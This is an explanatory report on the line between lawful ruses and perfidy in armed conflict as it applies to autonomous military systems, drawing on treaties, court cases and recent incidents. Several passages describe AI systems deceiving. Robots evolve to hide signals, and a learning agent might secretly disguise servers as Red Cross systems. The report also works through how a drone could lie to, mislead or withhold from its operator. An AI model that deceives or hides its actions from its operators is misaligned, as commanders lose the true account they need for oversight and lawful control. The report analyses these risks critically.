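# Lawful Ruses and Perfidy in Autonomous Military Systems

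## Deception in war and the machines that practise it

Military deception is the practice of misleading an enemy about one's forces, positions or plans. The law of armed conflict, which binds the parties to a war, permits most of it. A commander may put up dummy tanks, hide real ones under netting and fill the radio with false traffic. The law forbids a narrower set of tricks, those that exploit an enemy's respect for the law in order to kill him. These rules developed around people deceiving other people, but armed forces now hand more of their sensing, moving and firing to machines that choose some of their own actions. Such machines can both deceive an enemy and be deceived by one. The United States is planning a command built around them. Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that the memo setting deadlines for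 the command came exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei describe a hypothetical attack in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). A convoy moves along a contested highway at dusk. The defenders' surveillance platform detects it and classifies the vehicles as medical, because they transmit recognised humanitarian transponder codes, move like an evacuation and carry digital signatures that match a registry of protected vehicles. The platform recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification and withholds authority to strike. Minutes later the convoy releases loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area before they dive on a target, and the unprepared defenders suffer casualties. The vehicles were unmanned carriers that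 the attackers had sent to get as deep as possible into contested ground before the launch. White, Kwik and Velenczei think the scenario is plausible because armed forces increasingly rely on automated classification when they decide what to attack.

*Protected status* is legal immunity from attack. Civilians, medical units, the wounded and people who surrender have it. An ambulance crew collecting casualties is protected, but that protection does not extend to a tank crew parked beside them. A *ruse of war* is an act meant to mislead an enemy, such as using an inflatable tank to draw a missile. It is lawful because it breaks no rule of armed conflict and does not abuse trust in legal protection. *Perfidy* means inviting an enemy to believe that someone is legally protected, with intent to betray that belief. Soldiers commit perfidy when they wave a white flag and then shoot the people who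 come forward to accept their surrender.

The soldier who walked towards the white flag died because he followed the law, while the gunner who fired at the inflatable tank only misjudged the battlefield. The same distinction applies to the convoy case. If the carriers had posed as a military supply column of little value, the defenders might still have held their fire to save ammunition, but the trick would have been an ordinary ruse. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, defines perfidy, and lawyers dispute whether fooling a machine can meet that definition.

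### What counts as deception

Psychologists mostly define deception as fostering or maintaining a false belief in someone else's mind. That definition suits the soldier at the white flag but fits the surveillance platform badly, since software has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011), an early attempt to give robots the capacity to deceive, adopts Bond and Robinson's broader definition of deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Wagner and Arkin preferred it because it covers unconscious and unintended deception as well as deliberate deception.

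The definition implies five steps. The deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, the target receives and interprets it, and the interpretation influences what the target does. Wagner and Arkin's example is a grasshopper coloured like rock and moss. The insect plans nothing, yet the predator sees its colouring, takes it for empty ground, and does not strike. The convoy fits the same steps, with a transponder in place of the colouring and a classifier in place of the predator's eye.

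The requirement that deception benefit the deceiver is hard to apply to machines. A carrier vehicle has no interests, so the benefit has to be that of the side that sent it. If a machine misleads its own operator, the only "benefit" on its side may be a higher score on whatever its training rewarded. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, find the standard definitions from biology and philosophy inadequate and instead define a deceptive state as one whose function is to cause misinformation. This definition suits machines because a function can come from a designer's plan or from a process of selection. Bond and Robinson's wording is simpler and adequate for most purposes. Neither definition requires intent, but perfidy does. A machine can therefore deceive under either definition, but deciding whether the deception was perfidious requires examining the people behind it. White, Kwik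 and Velenczei look for intent in those who design, deploy or direct the system.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the theory of the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who called deception "the distortion of perceived reality" and held that a deceiver can achieve it only by hiding the true or showing the false. Wagner and Arkin imagine a robot on a base that enemy soldiers are about to overrun. If the robot slips quietly into the left-hand corridor, it hides the true. If it also leaves muddy tracks leading to the centre corridor, it shows the false. Most real schemes combine the two, as the convoy did when it concealed its drones and displayed an ambulance's credentials. Whether a deception hides or shows does not settle whether it is lawful. Camouflage netting hides the true and a dummy tank shows the false,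 and both are ruses. Hiding a gun in an ambulance to ambush the enemy can serve perfidy, as can showing a false white flag.

Either form of deception has to suit its target. Wagner and Arkin point out that green paint is no camouflage against a robot that sees in infrared. Signals that mislead machines but mean nothing to people matter more for the law. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a transmission that people would take for random noise but an opposing classifier would identify as a medical convoy. A human supervisor could watch the whole exchange without noticing the deception.

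### Remote control, automation and autonomy

A person chooses less of a deception when the machine selects more of its own actions. Someone at a console picks each action of a remotely operated vehicle, so that person has chosen any false signal it sends. An automated system gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger. For example, a dispenser on an aircraft releases flares whenever a sensor detects an incoming missile. An autonomous system, once activated, selects some of its own actions. If told to cross a valley unobserved, it might wait for dark, take a longer route or send a decoy ahead, and its operator may not know in advance which it will do.

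One vehicle can mix all of these, with a remote pilot for the weapon and autonomous software for the route. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. American policy rests on the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Noah Tan complains in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that people routinely conflate the separate categories of autonomy. The directive's wording may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every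 year after that. The broader definition is more useful for studying deception than one built around targeting, because a drone that never fires can still broadcast a false identity.

A system trained by reward can learn to deceive without its designer having chosen the deception. The designer sets a goal, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. By contrast, a programmer who writes an instruction to transmit a false position has chosen that deception directly.

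*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes a simulation of 100 groups of ten robots, each group in an arena with a food source and a poison source. A robot gained a point for every unit of time near the food and lost one for every unit near the poison, and the experimenters bred each new generation from the best-scoring fifth. Every robot could flash a blue light that the others could see. At first the robots flashed at random. Because successful robots stayed near the food, their flashes drew rivals to it, and only eight of the ten could feed at once. After about fifty generations, the robots were much less likely to flash near the food than near the poison. In the last ten of 500 generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never flashed near the food.

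Nobody had programmed the concealment. Wagner and Arkin describe related work by Floreano and others in which robots evolved to signal food where there was none, so both of Bell and Whaley's forms of deception have appeared without a designer asking for them. However, the experimenters set up the competition that rewarded deceit, and the robots were very simple. The results show that unplanned deception can arise, but not how often it would arise in a military system.

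In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider a software agent that learns by trial and error to defend a military network. The agent might learn from its data that attackers tend to leave Red Cross systems alone, then disguise its own servers as Red Cross servers without its operator's knowledge. Kwik and Wiese base their argument on what such agents can already do, and cite no incident. If they are right, a system could learn a forbidden deception that its designer never chose.

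### Enemies, operators and third parties

A military machine may deceive the adversary within the limits set by legal protections, but it must report truthfully to its operator, the person or command that deploys it, directs it and answers for it.

The remaining group is medics, the wounded, civilians and people trying to surrender. They take no part in the exchange between the carriers and the classifier, but they may be harmed as a result. The next convoy to transmit those codes may have patients on board, and the defenders will have good reason to make their software less likely to accept the codes. White, Kwik and Velenczei call the underlying problem a "compliance paradox", because the more faithfully a military builds its systems to respect signals of protection, the more an unscrupulous enemy can exploit them. If the law did not prohibit such exploitation, states would have a strong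 incentive to make their machines disregard the signals. Software also makes the abuse easy to repeat, since a spoof that works once can be installed across a whole fleet.

Research on signalling partly supports this worry. In the experiment by Mitri and colleagues, the robots' attraction to blue light fell as the light became less informative, though it never disappeared. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* reports a similar result for simulated agents that reason about one another. Some learned to send misleading signals, and their counterparts defended themselves by partly ignoring what they saw. In the model in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, total deception would leave listeners no reason to attend to a signal, but a mixture of honest and deceptive signals can last as long as the deception does not overwhelm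 the rest. This is less reassuring for the red cross than for communication in general, because a gunner who trusts a false ambulance may be killed, while a robot that follows a false light only loses some feeding time. It would presumably take far fewer deceptions before gunners stopped holding their fire.

### What honesty towards an operator requires

The US Office of Naval Research funded Wagner and Arkin's work, which was intended for military use. In *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin nonetheless asked how anyone could ensure that robotic deception stays in that setting, and warned that people might one day be unable to trust their own devices. The worry is reasonable, because a machine that can predict what an observer will infer, and choose a signal to exploit that inference, has a skill that works on any observer, including its operator.

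Armed forces have a practical reason to care about deception. Department of Defense policy calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which they cannot do when their information is false.

A drone can give its operator a false picture by lying, misleading or withholding. Suppose a reconnaissance drone has orders to avoid a village but flies over it. It lies if it reports that it kept to its route. It misleads if it reports, accurately, that it was on the route at 14:00 and again at 14:20, and leaves the operator to fill in the rest. It withholds if it sends no track for those twenty minutes. Misleading is worse than withholding in one respect, because an operator who sees a gap can ask about it, but the two accurate reports give her no reason to ask.

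A false radio message, a selective leak and plain silence can all be lawful ruses against an enemy, so the distinctions between them carry little legal weight there. They matter a good deal when a system deals with its own operator. Honesty towards the operator means giving one's own side a true and sufficiently complete account of what the system did, plans and knows, including its deceptions. This rules out lies, misleading selections and omissions that matter. The account is sufficiently complete if it supports the decisions the operator must make and answer for. It need not include every sensor reading, since too much data can also hide important facts, but it must record which false signals the system has sent or intends to send, and whether any of them imitates protected status. Without that record, a commander cannot stop a perfidious act in time, and friendly units may be fooled by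 their own side's decoys.

A system can also be honest and wrong. In the convoy case, the surveillance platform passed a false classification to the system that controlled the weapons, but it was not dishonest, because the enemy had fooled it. If the platform had also reported its grounds and its level of confidence, someone might have had reason to doubt the classification.

Can engineers build one system that lawfully misleads an adversary and stays honest with its operator? The two aims could conflict. A report that informs the operator may also inform an enemy who intercepts it, and a system rewarded in training for successful deception may deceive more than its intended target. Treaties, manuals and court rulings set the limits on what a fighter may do to an enemy, and the use of decoys and false signals in past wars shows how armies work within those limits or break them. These texts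 don't explicitly address machines deceiving machines, so applying them to such cases requires legal argument. Formal models of planning can establish whether a single course of action can mislead one observer and inform another, given assumptions about what each sees. Experiments with robots test whether such tricks work on people and how they affect trust, while experiments with language models bear most directly on whether a system that can deceive a target will also deceive the people in charge of it. Official requirements show what governments already demand before they field such a system, and how far those demands meet an operator's need for a true account.

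## The rules in treaties, manuals and court rulings

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I makes it unlawful to "kill, injure or capture an adversary by resort to perfidy". It defines perfidy as acts "inviting the confidence of an adversary to lead him to ..." that the law of armed conflict protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, "with intent to betray that confidence". It gives four examples: pretending to surrender or to want to negotiate under a flag of truce; pretending to be disabled by wounds or sickness; pretending to be a civilian; and pretending to have protected status by using the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or of a state outside the conflict. The same article permits ruses and gives four examples: camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

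### The elements of perfidy

Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, divide the definition of perfidy into an identifiable act, an invitation to believe in legal protection, and an intentional betrayal of that belief. To breach Article 37, the act must also result in the death, injury or capture of someone on the enemy side.

The deceptive act in perfidy can be making a gesture, wearing a garment or sending a message. Staying out of sight is presumably not enough, since a hidden sniper communicates nothing about anyone's legal status.

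A deception is perfidious only if it creates a false belief about legal protection, which excludes most of what armies lie about. In *Ruses and Perfidy*, Solis describes a battle of the 1880s in which sharpshooters serving Muhammad Ahmad, a rebel leader who called himself the Mahdi, pretended to retreat. They drew in an Egyptian government army of 7,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry and slaughtered most of it. Solis asks whether modern law would allow this. The wording of Article 37 would, because soldiers who run away remain lawful targets. The pursuers thought they were winning. They did not think the law required them to hold their fire, as they would have if the sharpshooters had pretended to surrender.

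Lawyers disagree about whether disguising a weapon as a civilian object can be perfidy. In 2008 a bomb hidden in what looked like a civilian vehicle reportedly killed the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus. Henderson and colleagues cite the debate that followed, in which Rogier Bartels argued that killing with military equipment disguised as a civilian object is perfidy and Kevin Jon Heller argued that it is not. Heller's answer fits the treaty's wording better. The relevant example in Article 37 is feigning "civilian, non-combatant status", which most naturally describes a person, and someone who walks past a parked car places no particular trust in it. A bomber who sat at the wheel pretending to be a commuter would be much closer to the example.

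Intent separates a treacherous surrender from a sincere one that goes wrong. A soldier who surrenders in good faith, then panics and grabs a rifle, has lost his protection, but he did not invite his captors' trust in order to betray it. Henderson and colleagues note that the law is unclear on whether to judge the betrayal objectively, from the act, or subjectively, from the deceiver's intent.

Article 37 protects only people from the consequences of perfidy, so soldiers who fake a surrender and use the lull to blow up an empty building or a parked car have not breached it. The trick must also cause the harm fairly directly. A 2020 article by Price in the *Harvard National Security Journal* takes this test from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of international law for cyber operations, which requires the perfidious act to be the "proximate cause" of the death or injury. In the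 Manual's example, a unit emails the enemy an offer to surrender at a certain place some days later, then ambushes the troops who come to accept. The unit has broken the rule even if none of those troops had heard of the email, because it deceived whoever dispatched them. The Manual's experts disagreed over whether deceiving only a computer could count as perfidy.

Article 44 of the Protocol adds an exception for guerrillas who cannot always distinguish themselves from civilians. Such a fighter does not commit perfidy by going without a uniform if he carries his weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack.

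### What the other texts leave out

The Union issued the Lieber Code to its armies in 1863, during the American Civil War. Solis quotes its principle that military necessity "admits of deception, but disclaims acts of perfidy". Article 101 allowed even the death penalty for "clandestine or treacherous attempts to injure an enemy". The Code was stricter than any later rules in that an attempt was enough, so a false surrender could be punished by death even if it failed to hurt anyone.

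Article 23(b) of the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbids fighters "to kill or wound treacherously individuals belonging to the hostile nation or army". It dropped the earlier reference to attempts, and it does not define treachery or mention capture or property. In 1977, Article 37 of Additional Protocol I defined perfidy and added capture to the prohibition. Both provisions apply, though Henderson and colleagues report disagreement about whether treachery and perfidy mean the same thing and, if not, which is broader.

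The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, returned to the older, shorter list, making treacherous killing or wounding a war crime but omitting capture. A commander who takes prisoners with a false truce therefore breaches the Protocol without committing this crime. The court's official elements of the offence require that the perpetrator "invited the confidence or belief of one or more persons", which brings the Protocol's idea of perfidy into the Hague wording. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to proving international crimes, finds no international case law on the offence, so any account of how judges would apply it is a prediction.

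| Text | Requires death, injury or capture | Covers capture | Covers damage to property | Reaches civil wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieber Code, Article 101 (1863) | No, an attempt is enough | Not named | Not named | Yes, the Union wrote it for one |
| Hague Regulations, Article 23(b) (1907) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 37 (1977) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rome Statute (1998) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

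The perfidy rule's omission of property used to matter little, because a tank or ship destroyed by treachery generally had people inside. It matters more when the vehicle has no crew. An army that fakes a surrender to lure an enemy's unmanned vehicles within range, and then destroys them, has not killed, injured or captured anyone.

### States outside the Protocol, and civil wars

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Treacherous killing and wounding are still unlawful for both countries. Henderson and colleagues point out that the Hague Regulations remain the operative treaty law for states that have not joined the Protocol. Israel is not a party to the Hague treaty either, but its Supreme Court treats the Regulations as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. Price writes that lawyers generally regard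 Article 37 itself as customary law.

It is less certain that perfidy covers capture, though most American sources include it. The law governing US military commissions, which try suspected terrorists at Guantanamo Bay, defines perfidy as using a person's misplaced confidence "in killing, injuring, or capturing" that person. A US Army training text, *Treachery and Perfidy*, likewise describes feigning as treachery that ends in the killing, wounding or capture of the enemy. In 1987 Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said that the United States supported the perfidy rule, including its coverage of capture, but not the Protocol's broad ban on enemy uniforms. Price, however, describes the offence as requiring death or injury. For Israel, the answer depends on whether the Protocol's addition of capture has become customary law. This matters in practice because Israeli undercover units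 dress as Palestinian civilians to seize suspects.

Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards for civil wars, does not mention perfidy or treachery, and neither does Additional Protocol II, which expands on those standards. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded in its study of customary law that perfidy is prohibited in every kind of armed conflict. According to Henderson and colleagues, the ICRC also found in that study no clear and consistent practice among states, which define perfidy in different ways. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Tadić* case in 1995 that the ban applied to civil wars, but some commentators doubted this.

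Those doubts may be out of date, since the Rome Statute makes it a crime to kill or wound a "combatant adversary" treacherously in a civil war. A commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network interprets that phrase broadly, to cover anyone who takes part in the fighting for the other side. Richard Jackson finds further support for the rule in recent US military commission cases and argues that civil wars need it because protecting civilians is the central task in them. Together, these sources make a fairly strong case that killing by perfidy is unlawful in a civil war. The case for a ban on perfidious capture in a civil war is much weaker, and no text covers perfidious damage to property.

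### Emblems, neutral signs and enemy uniforms

Articles 38 and 39 prohibit certain false signals whether or not anyone gets hurt. Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the other emblems and signals that the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol establish. It also bans deliberate misuse of other recognised protective signs, including the flag of truce and the emblem for cultural property, and any use of the United Nations emblem without the organisation's permission. Price calls the prohibition on misusing such emblems "absolute". An army that drives an ammunition truck painted with a red cross breaks the law even if the truck never meets the enemy.

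Article 39 prohibits any use of the flags, insignia or uniforms of neutral states during an armed conflict. It prohibits the use of enemy uniforms only during an attack or to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations", so a party may still use them for purposes such as training exercises or an escape from a prison camp. The article does not change the existing rules on spying or on flags at sea. The rules on flags allow a warship to fly a false flag until it opens fire.

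These rules restrict which signs a force may display. Henderson and colleagues find no general duty to mark land vehicles, though military aircraft must carry marks. An army may send out a captured tank in plain paint, but it must first remove the enemy's markings.

Wearing enemy uniform is not normally perfidy under Article 37, so Article 39 covers it separately. A sentry who sees his own army's uniform holds his fire because he takes the wearer for a comrade. He is not applying the law of armed conflict, which gives a soldier no immunity from attack for looking like a friend. Neutral and United Nations uniforms are different because they signal that the wearer is outside the fight. Killing an enemy while wearing a neutral state's uniform breaches Articles 37 and 39, and killing one under the United Nations emblem breaches Articles 37 and 38.

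### Skorzeny and the American uniforms

The best-known prosecution over enemy uniforms ended in acquittal. In August and September 1947, a US military court in Germany tried Otto Skorzeny and nine other officers of the 150th Panzer Brigade, which he commanded. The main accusations listed in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Otto Skorzeny and Others* (1949) were that they entered combat in American uniform and treacherously fired on and killed American soldiers, and that they wrongfully took uniforms and Red Cross parcels from a prisoner-of-war camp.

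In October 1944, Hitler commissioned Skorzeny to raise a special force for the Ardennes offensive. According to the report in the ICRC's *United States Military Court in Germany, Trial of Skorzeny and Others*, the men learned English, American mannerisms and the use of American vehicles and weapons. They were to pass through the American lines in American uniform and seize objectives in the rear, including three bridges over the Maas. The plan relied on an armoured breakthrough, which failed. On 18 December, Skorzeny gave up on seizing the bridges and offered his brigade as ordinary infantry for an attack towards Malmedy.

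Several witnesses saw members of the brigade near the fighting in American uniform with German parachute overalls. The evidence that anyone fought dressed this way came from only two accounts. An American lieutenant, William O'Neill, testified that he had fought opponents in that dress around 20 December. One of the accused, Kocherscheidt, stated in an affidavit that he and some of his men had gone on a reconnaissance mission in American uniform during the attack. According to a review of the case reproduced by the military history site EUCMH (2022), Kocherscheidt also described killing an American soldier near St Vith while wearing an American uniform.

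The court acquitted all ten men on every charge and, as the review remarks, did not explain what it made of this testimony. Because the court gave no reasons, the case is weak support for the proposition lawyers often cite it for, that soldiers may wear enemy uniform until the shooting starts. The judges may have accepted that proposition, or they may have doubted that these ten officers were responsible for the two incidents.

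The ICRC asks whether Skorzeny could have been acquitted if Protocol I had applied. He probably could not have been, if the court had held him responsible for the infiltration. Crossing enemy lines in enemy uniform to seize bridges "favours" a military operation even if nobody fires a shot, so it would breach Article 39. It would still not be perfidy under Article 37, because soldiers wearing American uniforms were not claiming legal protection from American troops.

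### Al-Nashiri and the USS Cole

On 12 October 2000 suicide bombers brought a boat full of explosives alongside the destroyer USS Cole, which was refuelling in the Yemeni port of Aden, and killed 17 American sailors. The United States accuses Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi, of organising the attack. Perfidy is the first charge on the U.S. Army's published list, followed by murder in violation of the law of war, terrorism and several others. The charges also arise from an attempted attack on another American warship, USS The Sullivans, in January 2000, and the bombing of the tanker Limburg in 2002. A judge dismissed the Limburg charges in 2014 and the government appealed at once.

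The perfidy charge rests on the claim that the bombers posed as harmless civilians, which is one of Article 37's own examples. The charge is harder to prove than that suggests. Perfidy is an offence only in an armed conflict, and the bombing came eleven months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the prosecution must show that hostilities between the United States and al-Qaeda had already begun. The commission's definition also refers to killing the same "person or persons" whose confidence the attacker invited. Read literally, that would exclude sailors who were below deck and never saw the boat. The *Tallinn Manual*'s treatment of the surrender email supports a broader reading, because the deceived officer and the dead soldiers in that example are different people.

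The case has moved very slowly. Al-Nashiri has been in American custody since 2002, first in a secret CIA prison, where he was harshly interrogated, and since 2006 at Guantanamo Bay. The government has sought the death penalty since 2011. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out more than four years of rulings by a former judge in the case, according to the American Bar Association's *Federal Government Unsuccessfully Seeks to Reinstate Rulings*. In February 2026 a Pentagon official rejected a plea agreement that would have capped the sentence at life in prison, according to Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Pentagon Official Rejects Plea Deal in U.S.S. Cole Bombing Case* (2026).

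*Trial Judge Finds Defendant in USS Cole Bombing Case Competent* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported the late-October ruling that cleared the way for the trial, and described the case as the first capital case before the Guantanamo commission. The trial opened with jury selection on 2 November (Al-Monitor, *Trial of accused USS Cole attack mastermind opens at Guantanamo*, 2026), and by 19 November the court had recessed with eight jurors chosen (Rosenberg, *Guantanamo Dispatches*, 2026). There was no verdict by 2 December, when Pfeiffer, Yu and Pierre (2026) discussed the case in *Why the case against the accused mastermind of the U.S.S. Cole attack*. A conviction for perfidy would show how one American tribunal interprets the American offence, but would not bind an international court.

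### Why the line falls where it does

Medieval knights condemned treachery as dishonourable, and some of that feeling survives in the word perfidy, but the modern justification for the rule is more practical. Price finds two purposes in it, both of which depend on trust. The first is to preserve ways to end a war. If soldiers expect every white flag to hide an ambush, they will stop accepting surrenders, and the fighting can end only when one side has destroyed the other. The second, which Price considers more important, is to assure fighters that the enemy may not lawfully exploit their restraint towards civilians, medics and the wounded to kill them.

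The Army training text likewise states that combatants find it hard to respect protected people once they have learned from experience to suspect a trick.

This reasoning also explains why the law permits so many other deceptions. An army fooled by a dummy tank will inspect the next tank more carefully, which does no harm to the wounded. Watts's *Law-of-War Perfidy* quotes the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, who stated the principle in 1737. He held that every deceit of an enemy was lawful, "perfidy only excepted", because two enemies cease to be enemies with respect to a promise between them. Using a dummy tank is lawful because it breaks no such promise, unlike the misuse of a white flag.

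### Has the rule become too narrow?

Watts argued in 2014 that states had damaged the rule against perfidy by making it precise. He thinks soldiers once understood the rule as a general duty of good faith, and that twentieth-century treaties turned it into a formula "better suited to legal advisors and tribunals than to combatants". He distinguishes three grades of perfidy. Simple perfidy betrays trust in legal protection without causing death, injury or capture. Prohibited perfidy leads to one of those results. Grave perfidy, such as deliberately abusing the red cross to kill, is treated as a grave breach under the Protocol. He objects that simple perfidy damages trust as much as the other two but is largely left outside the rule. He believes that even one betrayal can permanently destroy the possibility of humanitarian dealings between enemies, and that only a broader definition, agreed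 among states, would repair the law.

*Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the present law fails in its purpose of stopping people from weakening humanitarian law by invoking its protections in bad faith. Corn (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, focuses on the requirement that perfidy produce a result, and proposes making attempted perfidy unlawful. That would restore something close to the Lieber Code's position. Under Article 37 as it stands, an attacker who feigns surrender and shoots breaches the rule only if he hits someone, although the enemy learns to distrust white flags either way.

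Price defends the narrow version of the perfidy rule. He argues that under a bare ban on treachery, the boundary between perfidy and ruses would depend on each side's sense of fairness, so soldiers could not know in advance which tricks were illegal. He also argues that the perfidy rule was never meant to work alone, because the bans on misusing emblems cover many of the cases it misses.

That answer works well for deceptions that use an emblem but poorly for those that do not, such as posing as a civilian, since civilians wear no badge. A fighter who poses as a farmer to reach an airfield and wrecks an unoccupied aircraft misuses no sign and hurts nobody, so Articles 37, 38 and 39 do not prohibit what he does. Article 44 does require combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack, and those who fail to meet even its minimum standard can lose prisoner-of-war status if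 captured. But that provision penalises him for how he fought and does not treat the abuse of civilian status as a wrong in itself. Corn's proposal would not cover him either if he meant to destroy only the aircraft. Watts's broader definition might, but it would lose some of the clarity that Price values.

### Questions to ask of any deception

A lawyer who has to judge a planned or completed deception can work through the rules in this order:

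1. Which of these texts bind the parties, and is this a war between states or a civil war?
2. Does the deception misuse a protective emblem, a flag of truce, a United Nations or neutral sign, or an enemy uniform, or break any other specific rule?
3. Does it invite the enemy to believe that the law protects someone?
4. Did the people responsible intend to betray that belief?
5. Did anyone on the enemy side die, suffer injury or fall captive as a result?

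In a war between two states that have both joined the Protocol, an unmarked dummy tank is a ruse. It misuses no sign, and it does not suggest legal protection because a real tank is a lawful target. There is therefore no need to examine intent or results. If an enemy aircrew dives to bomb the dummy and is shot down and killed by hidden guns, the dummy is still a ruse, because casualties count only when the deception abused trust in legal protection.

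A surrounded company sends a few men forward under a white flag to discuss a surrender it does not intend to make. The enemy stops firing for an hour, and the rest of the company slips away. Price uses a nearly identical example. The company's conduct meets the definition of perfidy because it invited trust in legal protection and meant to betray it. It does not breach Article 37, because the company killed, injured or captured nobody, but it is still unlawful as an improper use of the flag of truce.

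The answer is less clear if the company makes its false offer by radio and shows no flag. Article 38 covers recognised signs and signals, and an ordinary radio message is arguably neither. The trick cannot be a ruse, because Article 37 limits ruses to deceptions that do not invite confidence in legal protection, but it is not a prohibited form of perfidy either. Watts worries about this gap between ruses and prohibited perfidy.

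In the last case, the company raises the white flag, waits for enemy soldiers to walk out and accept the surrender, and opens fire. If it kills or wounds any of them, it has violated Article 37 and the Hague rule on treachery, and those responsible may have committed a war crime under the Rome Statute. If every shot misses, the only violation is the misuse of the flag. If the company holds its fire and takes the soldiers prisoner, Article 37 still forbids what it did, but the Hague rule and the Rome Statute's crime of treacherous killing or wounding do not cover it.

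## Decoys, disguises and false signals in use

Using a white flag to deceive is unlawful in the air, at sea and on land, but the rules on how a military vehicle must look differ between the three. In 2015, Henderson and colleagues examined how those rules apply to uncrewed vehicles, and cases similar to some of their hypothetical ones have since occurred. People chose the deception in every incident described here, even where software did some of the flying. The incidents therefore show how armed forces treat the line between ruses and perfidy, but very little about how a machine would treat it if it chose its own disguise. The sample is also skewed, because most accounts come from the deceiving side or from unnamed officials, and tricks that the enemy never noticed may never become public.

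### Aircraft and their markings

In a war between states, a military aircraft may attack only if it carries an exterior mark showing its nationality and military character. This rule of customary law goes back to the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, a code that a commission of jurists drafted in 1922 and 1923 but that never became binding. Henderson and colleagues apply the rule to uncrewed aircraft too, because the drafters wanted their code to cover all kinds of aircraft. They find no similar rule for civil wars.

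The marking rule is hard to apply to small drones. The Hague code calls for marks "as large as possible", but nobody on the ground could read a national emblem on a flying Wasp III, a US Air Force drone with a wingspan of 72 centimetres, or on a DelFly Micro, which weighs three grams. Henderson has argued that states may be moving towards a customary exemption for small unarmed drones. He and his co-authors left the question open for armed drones because, in 2015, all of them were still fairly large and carried marks. Armies now use small quadcopters as weapons in great numbers, so the question is open for a large share of the aircraft that attack people.

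The rule also affects the crew. On the better view, a pilot inside a marked aircraft needs no uniform, since being aboard already distinguishes him from civilians. A drone's crew is not aboard, and Henderson and colleagues conclude that its military members must wear uniform in a war between states, however far they are from the fighting. They acknowledge the counterargument that an act can only "invite confidence" if the enemy has some contact with it. That objection is hard to answer, at least for perfidy, because an enemy cannot trust the clothes of someone he never sees. A civilian at the controls is not feigning civilian status, so his clothes raise no question of perfidy, though he lacks a soldier's legal right to fight.

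Henderson and colleagues see no ban on building a drone to look like a bird, which makes the disguise camouflage. Armies have used horses, dogs and pigeons for centuries. The law neither gives animals special protection nor requires anyone to distinguish military pigeons from civilian ones, so an enemy who ignores a bird is not doing so out of respect for its legal status. Henderson and colleagues are less sure whether the drone must carry national markings, but think the answer is probably the same as for an undisguised drone of its size.

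Decoy drones are an easier case. Ukraine's air force has reported Russian raids that mix explosive-laden Shahed drones with cheap imitators, such as the Gerbera. The imitators draw fire away from the armed drones, which uses up air-defence ammunition and reveals the crews' positions. Like a dummy tank, such a decoy imitates a lawful target, and fitting some of them with a small warhead would not change that. The raid's planners choose the deception, and the decoy only has to fly and look convincing. Counts of decoys are uncertain because defenders cannot always tell whether a drone that vanished from their screens was armed.

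### The disguised aircraft over the Caribbean

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs, killing 11 people. In *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane*, a New York Times report of January 2026, Savage, Schmitt and colleagues cited unnamed officials who said the attack came from a secret aircraft with civilian-looking paint, no military markings and munitions carried inside the fuselage. The officials said the aircraft flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it, and the boat turned back towards Venezuela, apparently because they had seen it. Two people survived the first strike and seemed to wave at the aircraft from the wreckage before a second strike killed them.

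The aircraft is classified, and its type remains unknown. Plane-spotters had posted pictures of a white 737 with a blue stripe at St Croix airport in early September, but nobody has shown that it was the same aircraft. The Pentagon replied that every aircraft goes through a process to ensure it complies with the law of armed conflict, but did not explain this one's appearance. People evidently chose the paint and assigned the aircraft to the mission, and no account suggests that software was involved in either decision.

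The perfidy rule applies only in an armed conflict, and most specialists deny that the US was in one with the cartels. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) calls the boat strikes extrajudicial executions. An analysis in Just Security likewise holds that peacetime rules governed the September strike and made it unlawful, so the perfidy rule did not apply. The administration maintains that it is at war with the cartels, so critics have asked whether the strike would be lawful even if that were true.

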